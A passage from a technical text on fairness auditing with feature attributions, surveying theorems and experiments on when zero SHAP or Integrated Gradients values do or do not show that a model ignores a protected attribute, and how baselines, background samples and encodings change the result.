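A's attribution is zero for all real people whenever f(0,1) − f(1,0) equals f(1,1) − f(0,0), which is 0.4 here. Setting f(0,1) to 0.6 and f(1,0) to 0.2, the two points no real person occupies, also meets this condition and gives a model that uses only the district. That model gives real people the same scores as the model in the table, with the same attributions for both inputs, so data on real people's scores and attributions cannot distinguish the two models.

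A could be called redundant in this population, since no two real people share a district and differ in group. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that an input can have zero attribution without being redundant in this way. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, so some real cases agree on the second input but differ on the first, and the model gives these cases different scores. Still, the first input's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. They used linear programming, an optimization method, to choose outputs off the ring that would make those values zero. They note that Slack and colleagues had already used off-data outputs in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

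### When zero everywhere is enough

In both examples, the attributions are nonzero at points where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this must happen. They show that a model does not use an input anywhere on the extended support if and only if that input's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of that support. The result holds whether the background data are the real population or a version of it in which the inputs are independent.

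The proof is short with two inputs. Let h(a) be the average score over the background districts when the group is a. The attribution of A at (a, z) is (h(a) + f(a, z))/2, minus terms that don't involve a. If it is zero at all four points, then within each district h(a) + f(a, z) has the same value for both groups. Averaging over districts shows that 2h(a) is the same for both groups, so h(0) = h(1). Therefore f(0, z) = f(1, z) in each district, which is functional non-use. The first step requires attributions for both groups in the same district, and real people alone cannot provide these because no district contains both groups. With more inputs there are many overlapping averages, and the authors use the theory of Lie algebras to show that these averages still determine the model.

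The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing attributions. This breaks the links between inputs and, in the long run, produces every combination of their values. The attribution software needs no changes. In the lending example, the shuffled data contain all four combinations equally often. Using these data both as the background and as the cases to explain gives A an absolute attribution of 0.075 at every point, including the two where it was zero without shuffling.

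### How small is small enough?

Real audits rarely find exact zeros, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small attributions. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, the model f has d inputs, and an input's average absolute attribution over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some model g ignores that input and has a mean squared difference from f of less than d²ε over the same distribution.

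This standard is hard to meet. Suppose an auditor wants g to match the model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, which is a mean squared error of 0.0025. With 10 inputs, the average attribution must be at most 0.0025/100 = 0.000025. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.00000025.

Part of the strictness comes from averaging absolute values. The proof establishes the sharper result that the root-mean-square error is at most d times the root-mean-square attribution. An auditor who averages squares instead can therefore accept a root-mean-square attribution of 0.005 with 10 inputs.

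The limit on average absolute values can be relaxed too. The inputs are independent in the shuffled distribution, so v(S) is the best prediction of the score from the inputs in S, and adding an input to S cannot reduce the variance that this prediction explains. If we multiply each case's attribution for the input by its score and average over cases, we get the input's average gain in explained variance over all joining orders. The input joins last in 1/d of the orders, and its gain is then the mean squared error of the best model without it. The gains in the other orders are never negative, so that error is at most d times the average product. Attributions average zero over the shuffled distribution, so subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the average product unchanged. The scores then lie within 0.5 of zero, so the average product is at most ε/2 and the error is at most dε/2. For 10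 inputs, this raises the limit from 0.000025 to 0.0005.

It can't rise further in general. Consider 10 independent yes/no inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. An input changes the average output only when it joins last, so every attribution is +0.05 or −0.05. Changing any single input always flips the output, yet many auditors would dismiss attributions this small. The best model without that input returns 0.5 for everyone, and its mean squared error is 0.25, which is exactly 10 × 0.05/2.

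A small average error can hide serious use of a forbidden attribute if the affected group is small. If 2% of applicants belong to a group and the model lowers each member's score by 0.35, the best model without the group flag has a root-mean-square error of only 0.049. An auditor should set the acceptable error based on the size of the smallest protected group.

Most auditors use KernelSHAP instead of computing exact SHAP values. It samples groups of inputs, fits a weighted linear regression to the resulting scores and reports the coefficients as attributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result that bounds the distance between KernelSHAP's output and the true SHAP values, so they prove a separate bound for KernelSHAP. The bound is d²(ε + η), where ε is now the average KernelSHAP attribution over shuffled data and η is the gap between the computed values and those KernelSHAP approaches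 with unlimited samples. They cite Covert and Lee, who found this gap to be quite small. For 10 inputs and an error of 0.05, though, ε + η must stay below 0.000025. If the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling errors usually do, reducing it from 0.0025 to 0.000025 takes 10,000 times as many samples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating inputs, but they aim to make this widespread practice sound.

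### Relevance as logicians define it

A separate line of criticism starts from single decisions. A set of a case's inputs is sufficient if holding them at their actual values keeps the model's output the same however the other inputs vary. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. An input is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that could be changed to alter the output.

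*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares this notion with exact Shapley values for small logical functions. It treats all combinations of inputs as equally likely, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. One of its functions could describe a firm with two tests, P and Q. Applicants in group 1 must pass P, and applicants in group 0 must pass Q.

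An applicant's group determines which test counts. For an applicant in group 1 who passed both tests and got the job, the attributions are 0 for group, 0.375 for P and 0.125 for Q. All three inputs are relevant, because the minimal sufficient sets are {group, P} and {P, Q}. A flip test on this applicant would also miss the group's role, because someone who passed both tests gets the job in either group.

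This is an instance of a general recipe from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). The paper takes two copies of any rule, gives each copy its own inputs, and adds one more input that selects which copy applies. If the two copies have matching input values and both return 1, the selector's attribution is zero even though the selector is relevant. The recipe works for any odd number of inputs starting at three.

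Conversely, an input that is irrelevant to a prediction can get the largest attribution. One example in Marques-Silva and Huang behaves like an alarm that sounds when it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors has triggered. Suppose the alarm is on and no sensor has triggered. It would be silent even if it were off, yet the switch gets an attribution of 0.17, against −0.12 for each sensor.

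Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs. In 11.9% of them, a relevant input has zero attribution in at least one case. An irrelevant input has a nonzero attribution in at least one case in 99.7% of the functions, and the largest attribution in at least one case in 1.9%. Most of these functions are unlike anything people would deploy, so published models are better evidence. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two previously published decision trees. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible cases for a medical tree and in 16.8% for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. Relevant inputs with zero attribution were much rarer. The paper reports two such cases among the medical tree's 768, both involving the patient's zone of residence (rural, peri-urban or urban).

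The two kinds of mismatch have different consequences for an audit. A model functionally uses an input if and only if the input is relevant to at least one possible decision. A relevant input with zero attribution can therefore lead an auditor to clear a model that uses it. But when an input that is irrelevant to one decision has a nonzero attribution, the model does use it for some other decision, as the alarm does with its switch, so an auditor who reports functional use is right.

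The theorem about the extended support also limits what these examples show. All combinations of inputs are possible in them, so a relevant input can't have zero attribution in every case. If the applicant in group 1 had failed P and passed Q, the group's attribution would be −0.25. The examples are therefore an objection to clearing a model based on a few decisions, and an impossibility theorem strengthens that objection.

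### Objections and corrected scores

Reviewers did not immediately accept the critique. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, according to the paper's authors, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections in a later report.

One objection is that theirs is only one of several definitions of relevance. They reply that it follows a standard definition from the logic of abduction, and that counting only the smallest sufficient sets would not make any irrelevant input relevant. They add that an irrelevant input never appears in a minimal set of changes that alters the decision. Another objection is that they tested only one version of SHAP. They reply that versions with a single baseline had far more mismatches in their initial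 experiments.

These replies show that the definition is reasonable, but a Shapley value measures something different. For the rejected applicant in group 1 who failed P and passed Q, the only minimal sufficient set is {group, P}. Q is therefore irrelevant by that definition, and Huang and Marques-Silva count its attribution of 1/8 as an error. Yet if the firm had recorded this applicant in group 0, passing Q would have secured the job. Passing Q helps across all the combinations that the Shapley formula considers, and the 1/8 fairly reflects this. It misleads only a reader who takes it as a reason for this rejection. The zero for the group flag is harder to defend, at least as evidence that the model didn't use the flag.

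The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but applying it to a different value function. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the decision and v(S) = 0 if they are not. Adding an input to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or +1 and contributions can't cancel. An input's corrected score is zero if and only if the input is irrelevant. For the applicant who passed both tests, the corrected scores are 1/6 for group, 2/3 for P and 1/6 for Q. For numerical outputs, the auditor first chooses how large a change counts as a different result.

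Other papers vary the scheme. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) relates such scores to power indices, which measure a voter's influence in an election. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the faults.

Corrected scores are hard to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva infer that no efficient method can produce scores that are zero exactly for the irrelevant inputs of these circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The tool nuSHAP therefore samples the orders in which inputs are added, so it may report zero for a relevant input because the sample missed the orders in which that input mattered.

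For complex models, nuSHAP also checks sufficiency only against a finite set of cases, which may be the training data. This can falsely suggest that a model uses forbidden information. For example, the lender's model reads only the district, but in the population where group and district always match, fixing a real person's group also fixes their district and therefore the model's score. The group is then sufficient by itself, and the corrected attribution scores are 1/2 for the group and 1/2 for the district, although the model never reads the group. Shuffling the columns would solve this problem too.

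The overlap between nuSHAP's rankings and SHAP's varies by data set, although Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation" between them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasizes the top few inputs, they measured an average overlap of 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers and close to 0 for images of handwritten digits.

### Which zero identifies which kind of non-use

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind a zero attribution establishes. For example, Integrated Gradients is meant to detect whether the model's function uses an input, but the XOR case shows that a zero at one point does not establish that the function ignores the input, even locally.

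A zero attribution at every point of a box that contains the baseline does show that the model ignores the input within that box, provided that the model's slopes are continuous. If the attribution stays at zero as the case moves outwards along a straight line from the baseline, the running total of the slopes never changes, so the slope must be zero all along the line. Baseline Shapley has the same property when the attribution is zero for every combination of values.

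The argument about explained variance also applies to conditional SHAP, but with real cases in place of shuffled ones. If an input's conditional SHAP attribution is zero for every real case, then adding that input never improves the prediction of the score, whatever other inputs are already known. For a group flag, this implies conditional statistical non-use and equal average scores across groups. It does not establish demographic parity, because groups with equal averages can have different score distributions. It also does not establish functional non-use, which depends in part on how the model scores combinations of inputs that nobody has.

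| Exact result for an input | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Slope is zero at one case | Zero slope there, and nothing about nearby cases |
| Baseline Shapley, interventional SHAP or Integrated Gradients is zero at one case | No kind of non-use |
| Interventional SHAP is zero for every real case | Functional non-use if all combinations of values occur, otherwise nothing |
| Interventional SHAP is zero on the whole extended support | Functional non-use on the extended support |
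| Conditional SHAP is zero for every real case | Conditional statistical non-use and equal average scores |
| Corrected score is zero at one case, with all combinations checked | Irrelevance to that decision |
| Corrected score is zero at every possible case | Functional non-use |

None of these results establishes causal or predictive non-use.

The rows that establish functional non-use require attributions at every combination of input values. Twenty yes/no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so an auditor will usually have to sample them and can then only bound the average error. At each sampled combination, a flip test of a yes/no flag needs only two runs of the model, and the flag's two effects can't cancel because the test never averages them.

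## Can a single attribution detect dependence better than guessing?

An auditor may have only one list of attributions for one case, such as the explanation a lender gives a rejected applicant. A zero in that list doesn't establish that the model doesn't use the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing, even if it weighs all the attributions together. Their result applies when the question is how the model behaves near the case and the model could be almost any function.

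### The audit as a hypothesis test

Suppose the applicant is 50 and the forbidden attribute is age. The null hypothesis is that changing the age by up to five years, with everything else fixed, never changes the score. The alternative is that some such change moves the score by at least 0.05. The auditor sees the attributions of all inputs and applies a possibly randomized rule to reach a verdict.

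The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of reporting use across all models that satisfy the alternative. Its specificity is its lowest probability of reporting non-use across all models that satisfy the null hypothesis. Low sensitivity means false clearances, and low specificity means false accusations. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A rule that ignores the attributions and reports use with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which sum to 1.

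Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for detecting dependence from a single attribution can have sensitivity and specificity that sum to more than 1.

### Same attributions, different behaviour

A hypothetical lender computes a score by dividing income in thousands by 100 and adding a term that depends only on age. The applicant is 50 and earns 60,000, and the baseline is a 30-year-old who earns 40,000. The table gives the age term in four possible models. The term is linear between adjacent ages in the table, and also beyond 55.

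| Age term | At 30 | At 45 | At 50 | At 55 | Attribution of age | Slope at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls throughout | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Rises, then falls | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Falls, then stays level | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

Income gets an attribution of 0.2 in every model. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree here because each score is a sum of separate functions of age and income. The attribution of age is therefore the age term at 50 minus the age term at 30, which gives no information about the term's value at 49 or 51.

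The model that ignores age and the model whose age term rises and then falls have identical attributions, but the second lowers the score by 0.01 for every year past 45. If a rule reports use with probability p when the attributions are 0 for age and 0.2 for income, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. Unlike the zeros in the previous section, which came from interactions between inputs, this zero requires no interactions. It also requires no sudden jumps, since none of the age terms changes by more than 0.014 a year.

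The general proof builds such a pair from any two models, f, which satisfies the null hypothesis, and h, which satisfies the alternative.

1. For each input k, choose a function gₖ of that input alone that is zero near the case's value and equals some number cₖ at the baseline's value. A straight ramp that starts outside the neighbourhood will do, and one unit of a typical neural network can compute it.
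2. Add gₖ to f. The scores near the case stay the same, while the baseline's score changes by cₖ.
3. By the dummy axiom, gₖ contributes nothing to the attributions of the other inputs. By completeness, it therefore contributes 0 − cₖ to the attribution of input k.
4. By linearity, adding all the ramps changes each attribution by −cₖ. Set cₖ to f's attribution for input k minus h's. The new model behaves exactly like f near the case and has exactly h's attributions.

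For interventional SHAP, the ramps need an average of cₖ over the background data.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous and that the baseline, or some of the background data, lies outside the neighbourhood in question, so that there is room for a ramp. It also assumes that the auditor can't rule out the bent models in advance. Neural networks easily satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't, because a linear model can't change far from the case without also changing near it.

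Step 3 also uses the dummy axiom, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy. Completeness and linearity, as defined in the earlier table of axioms, would not be enough on their own. With two inputs, a method could assign the model's slope at the case to the first input and the rest of f(x) − f(x′) to the second. This method would satisfy both axioms, and the auditor could learn as much from the first attribution as from the slope.

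*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness contradicts a local version of the dummy axiom, under which an input that has no effect within some distance of the case gets zero. This rules out one obvious way to make a complete method describe the model's behaviour near the case. Suppose a model is constant near the case but has a different score at the baseline. The local axiom makes every attribution zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores.

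### Why the plain gradient escapes

The gradient is the list of the model's slopes at the case. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The ramps in the proof are flat near the case, so they don't affect the gradient. In the table, the slope at 50 separates the two models that use age near 50 from the two that don't.

This works in general for very small changes. Suppose the slope in age can't change by more than β per year of age. Moving the age by t years changes the score by t times the slope, with an error of at most βt²/2. The null hypothesis is that no move of up to δ years changes the score by more than δε/2, and the alternative is that some such move changes it by more than δε. An auditor who reports that the model uses age when the slope exceeds 3ε/4 in size is always right if δ is below ε/(2β). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, that covers changes of less than five years.

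But the auditor has to know β. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such a limit, wiggles too small to alter any score noticeably can give an otherwise linear function any slope at a chosen point. The slope of a smooth model at a point does describe the model within a small enough neighbourhood, but an auditor who sees only the slope can't tell how small that neighbourhood must be.

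### Networks that nobody bent

Sensitivity and specificity, as defined above, depend on the worst-case model in the class, but ordinary training might rarely produce a score that rises until 45 and then falls. If an auditor considers the four models in the table equally likely, an attribution of zero leaves even odds that the model uses the feature near 50. An auditor with good reason to expect steady trends could learn something from that attribution.

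Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks. One task, recourse, was to determine whether raising an input slightly would give a better average output than lowering it slightly. The other was to identify spurious features, here meaning inputs that can change slightly without affecting the output.

The results are ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold on the attribution. Random guessing gives the diagonal. The rates are averages, so a method could rise well above the diagonal despite the theorem. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed close to the diagonal, and simpler gradient-based methods did better on some of the tasks. Querying the model repeatedly around the case can outperform more complex attribution methods.

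This is better evidence about practice than the theorem is, since nobody designed these networks to deceive. But it still concerns small changes around single cases. These curves don't measure how often an auditor could use attributions to determine correctly whether a model uses race or age anywhere.

*The Attribution Impossibility* addresses a separate problem, which arises when a model is retrained. If two equally good models rely on two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both models unless it leaves the pair unordered. The paper includes a computer-checked proof. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what an auditor can infer about one fixed model, where this conflict doesn't arise.

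### Accusations and clearances

The same limit applies to global functional non-use, although the two error rates are then very different. One possible rule is to report use whenever the attribution of age is not exactly zero. A model that never uses age always gets zero, so the rule never falsely reports use and its specificity is 1. The model whose age term rises and then falls does use age but also always gets zero, so the rule's sensitivity is 0. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss.

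The rule is no better than guessing by the theorem's measure, but unlike a coin flip, it is always correct when it flags a model for using forbidden information. A regulator could reasonably use it to look for violations, but a developer could not use it to certify that a model doesn't use the information.

The assumption of continuous inputs also matters for audits, because many forbidden attributes are flags. A flag can't be changed slightly, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. The trick behind the theorem still works for Baseline Shapley if another input is continuous. Suppose a model takes a group flag and income as inputs, and the case and the baseline differ in both. The flag's effects at the two incomes can cancel, as they do in XOR. Both inputs can even have any chosen attributions without changing the model's scores at the case's income, because its two scores at the baseline's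 income are free to vary. This version requires an interaction between the flag and income.

### Does it help to look at more cases?

In the table, the age term that rises and then falls gets an attribution of zero at 50, but 0.05 at 45 and −0.05 at 55. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) base their reply to the theorem on this pattern. In their example, a model computes cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), and the attribution of x₁ is zero at x₁ = 1/4 even though the model uses x₁. They argue that an attribution measures the height of a curve at one point and should not be used to measure its slope. They recommend that an auditor vary one input at a time and record the attributions, which together form what they call the SHAP trace. They restate the tests used by Bilodeau and colleagues and point out that all of them can be answered from the trace. They see no conflict with the theorem, because it concerns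 a single point.

That is correct, but it supports the use of attribution less than it may seem to. By completeness, the attributions at each point of the trace add up to the score there minus a constant. The auditor can therefore use the trace to answer questions about the score along the line, but could have answered them by reading the score directly, without computing any attributions.

Enouen and Liu regard interactions between inputs as the real limit of SHAP. They prove that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class has no interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model, meaning a sum of functions of single inputs, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that data set. Otherwise, they advise caution.

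| Task | Measure | Additive model | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle demand | Unexplained variance | 17.4% | 6.59% |
| Tree species in a forest | Accuracy | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| Bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 33.2% | 65.0% |

All three fail the check to some degree, and the photographs fail it by far the most. Passing it would not rule out the problem the theorem identifies, since all four models in the lending example are additive and one attribution still can't tell them apart.

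Günther and colleagues confirm this with a more general framework. In it, a person starts out knowing only that the model belongs to some class. Learning the model's score for one case rules out the models that give a different score, and an explanation of that score rules out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, at least some of the time, it also narrows the possible scores on a random sample of other cases. They describe this low bar as necessary but by no means sufficient for usefulness.

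Interventional SHAP does no better than guessing at detecting dependence in decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each read one input. The reason is easiest to see for a single tree. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the average score and the scores of points that share at least one input value with that case. A deep tree can put each of the other sampled cases in its own tiny region that excludes those points, so it can give those cases any scores without changing the attributions.

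SHAP becomes informative once the tree's depth has a known limit. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so a large enough sample exhausts them. A tree of depth 20 can have up to 1,048,576 regions, so the guarantee may be of little use for samples of ordinary size.

An explanation can prove functional use without being informative in this sense. A nonzero attribution rules out every model that never uses the input. But if all the inputs are continuous, two sampled cases will almost never differ only in that input, so knowing that the model uses it somewhere needn't restrict any of the sampled scores.

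Günther and colleagues show that the negative results for SHAP hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex model can satisfy each one by changing on an arbitrarily small part of the input space. This is consistent with the theorems about the extended support, which require zeros at every point or bound only an average error. An auditor with a finite sample needs more knowledge of the model to rule out that it uses the feature anywhere. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability conclusions from many explanations to future work.

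### Adding a guarantee about the neighbourhood

One kind of added knowledge is that the attributions are stable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes reporting SHAP values with bounds on how much they vary within a region around the case. If input i's attribution varies by at most εᵢ in that region, completeness implies that the score varies by at most the sum of the εᵢ. The paper shows that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues.

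For an audit, the bound would mean that no input has a large effect within the region. The bound loosens as inputs are added, so 20 inputs with a tolerance of 0.01 each allow the score to vary by 0.2. The guarantee also has to hold throughout the region, and the attributions of a few dozen neighbouring cases can only suggest that it does. The paper notes that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. Someone who can prove that the model is stable already has the bound on the score, which is better evidence of local non-use than the attribution.

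*VARSHAP* (2025) responds to the theorem by changing the method. It bases attributions on how much the model's output varies near the case being explained, so the model's behaviour far from that case no longer distorts them. But without the comparison to a distant baseline, the method cannot detect whether the model uses age for applicants unlike this one.

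## How far does the result depend on the baseline and the encoding?

An attribution measures a difference from a baseline, so an auditor can change the attribution by changing the baseline, without changing the model. The result also depends on how the forbidden attribute is encoded in the data.

Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands divided by 100, minus 0.3 if the applicant is a woman, and the lender grants loans at scores of 0.5 or more. A woman who earns 60,000 scores 0.3 and gets no loan. A man with the same income scores 0.6 and gets one. A flip test on sex changes every applicant's score by 0.3.

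### Inputs that match the baseline

Sex gets an attribution of −0.3 for every woman when the baseline is a man, and exactly zero when the baseline is a woman. Integrated Gradients gives zero because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input's value and the baseline's. Baseline Shapley gives zero because replacing the baseline's sex with an identical value never changes the score. In any model, both methods give zero to an input that matches its baseline value, however much the model relies on that input.

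The zero is correct as a division of credit, since a difference in score between two women can't be due to their sex. Men still get +0.3, so an auditor who looked at both sexes would notice the penalty, but one who saw only the explanations sent to rejected women would find a zero for sex in every one.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Many users of Integrated Gradients set every baseline input to zero. If a patient's blood sugar is also zero, it gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline image gives black pixels no attribution, even in a photograph of a killer whale.

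### Common values and small groups

Interventional SHAP averages over many references. For this lender, a woman's attribution for sex is −0.3 times the share of men in the background data, and a man's is +0.3 times the share of women. The last column of the table gives the mean absolute attribution over all applicants. The values in the three background rows apply when the applicants have the same mix of sexes as the background data.

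| Reference | Each woman | Each man | Average absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a man | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × share of women |
| Baseline: a woman | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 × share of men |
| Background: 50% women | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Background: 90% women | −0.03 | +0.27 | 0.054 |
| Background: 1% women | −0.297 | +0.003 | 0.006 |

When women make up 90% of the background data, a woman's attribution is small because most comparisons are with people of the same sex, as they were for the male mover in the earlier hiring example. Merrick and Taly say the method generally tends to give too little attribution to inputs whose values are common in the background data.

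When women are 1% of applicants, each woman's attribution is close to the full penalty, but the average absolute attribution over all applicants is only about 0.006. If a share p of both applicants and background cases are women, this average is 0.6p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.15, half the penalty. An auditor who dismisses averages below 0.05 would clear this lender whenever women make up less than about 9% of applicants.

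Averaging the attributions separately for men and women is more informative. The gap between men's and women's attributions is 0.3 in every row of the table because the lender subtracts the same amount from every woman. If the penalty varied with other inputs, the gap could be smaller than the penalty or even zero, as in the earlier population where every attribution was zero.

The spread of the individual comparisons can also show large attributions that cancel out in the average. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction that customers would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of day got an average attribution of 3, against 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative values mostly cancelled. In over 60% of the comparisons with single background cases, the hour had the largest attribution of any input.

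### Sampling the background data

Auditors often use only a sample of the background data, and 100 rows is a common size in SHAP's tutorials. If women are 1% of applicants, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no women. If an auditor uses a sample with no women both as the background and as the cases to explain, the attribution to sex will be exactly zero for everyone in it.

Merrick and Taly calculate a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the single-reference attributions. For the lender with 90% women, 100 background rows give each woman an interval of roughly −0.03 ± 0.018. In the bicycle model, the interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15 with 100 rows and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

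Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with different samples of 100 background rows while keeping the model and the person fixed. For one rejected applicant in a German credit data set, the top three inputs were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Some of this variation may come from the random choice of input combinations, which the experiments did not fully control.

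Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, found that larger background samples gave more stable SHAP values and rankings, and they recommend using as many representative rows as possible. But for the lender with 90% women, a larger sample only brings each woman's attribution closer to −0.03. Stable attributions can also be misleading. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that summarizing the background data by a few cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting attributions could differ sharply from those computed with the full data.

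### The search for a best baseline

Several studies have looked for a baseline that works well in general. Sturmfels and colleagues compared candidates on an image classifier: the image farthest from the one being explained, a blurred copy, two kinds of random noise, and images from the training data. They replaced the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the alternatives, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. They did not find a best baseline.

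Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular data sets, including COMPAS. No baseline was consistently best. Uniform noise, which had done well on images, and the input farthest from the one being explained both often failed to beat a random baseline. Baselines close to the real data generally did better.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the choice of baseline matters. It scores how well attributions rank pixels in 500 images. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to image, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

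Such scores also depend on a baseline, because a test that removes pixels must replace them with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, evaluated more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this can happen even for a linear model. If the test replaces inputs with zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the optimal methods, but if it adds uniform noise, the plain gradient is optimal. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information in an image and kept the image similar to real ones. Most were not neutral either, because the classifier confidently recognized some object in an image made only of the replacement.

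These tests also check the wrong inputs for an audit of non-use. They check whether inputs with large attributions affect the model's scores, but the auditor needs to know whether inputs with small attributions do too. With a woman as the baseline, the lender's income input would rank first for every woman whose income differs from the baseline's. Scrambling income would change the scores, so the baseline would seem to pass.

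Another proposal is to use a baseline on the model's decision boundary, where the model is undecided. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a neutral baseline must lie there. Their search finds such points and picks one for each case, and they test it on synthetic data.

For the lender, the boundary is a score of 0.5, which a woman reaches with an income of 80,000 and a man with 50,000. If the baseline is the woman on the boundary, the rejected woman who earns 60,000 gets an attribution of −0.2 for income and zero for sex. If the baseline is the man on the boundary, she gets +0.1 for income and −0.3 for sex. Both baselines are neutral in the sense that Morasso and colleagues require, but only the second shows the penalty for being a woman.

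### Letting the question fix the comparison

The baseline may be better understood as part of the question. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references deliberately, so that the attributions explain why a case differs from a specified group. In their example, a model rejected a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. The borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00, to two decimal places, relative to all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to accepted applicants. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

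The audit question can often determine which baseline to use. If the auditor asks whether an applicant's score would change if the form recorded the other sex, the baseline is the same applicant with only that entry changed. Completeness then attributes the entire score difference to sex, −0.3 for a woman, because no other input differs. This result is sound, but a flip test gives the same result without the attribution formula.

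A baseline chosen to answer a different question can guarantee that a forbidden input gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may be best served by an explanation that credits only things the applicant can change, such as education. They therefore use a baseline that matches the applicant on unchangeable inputs, such as age. If the lender also treats sex as unchangeable, every applicant's baseline has the applicant's own sex, so sex always gets zero attribution. The explanation may be useful advice, but it is not evidence that the lender ignores sex.

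Sometimes no baseline is the obvious choice. Sex recorded as a yes/no flag has one alternative value, but age has dozens. In the earlier model whose age term rises until 45 and then falls, a 50-year-old's age has an attribution of zero relative to a 30-year-old and −0.05 relative to a 45-year-old, and neither reference is more natural than the other. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether that merely postpones the problem, since someone must then choose the distribution of baselines. It seems to, because in the lender's table, changing only the mix of references moves a woman's attribution from −0.03 to −0.297.

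### Grouping ages and merging categories

Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on how the data record an attribute. Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied ordinary encoding choices, such as sorting ages into ranges or merging racial categories, in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). They used two data sets from the 2018 American Community Survey in Virginia. One has 46,144 people and eight inputs for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 inputs for predicting whether someone has public health insurance. The models were ensembles of decision trees.

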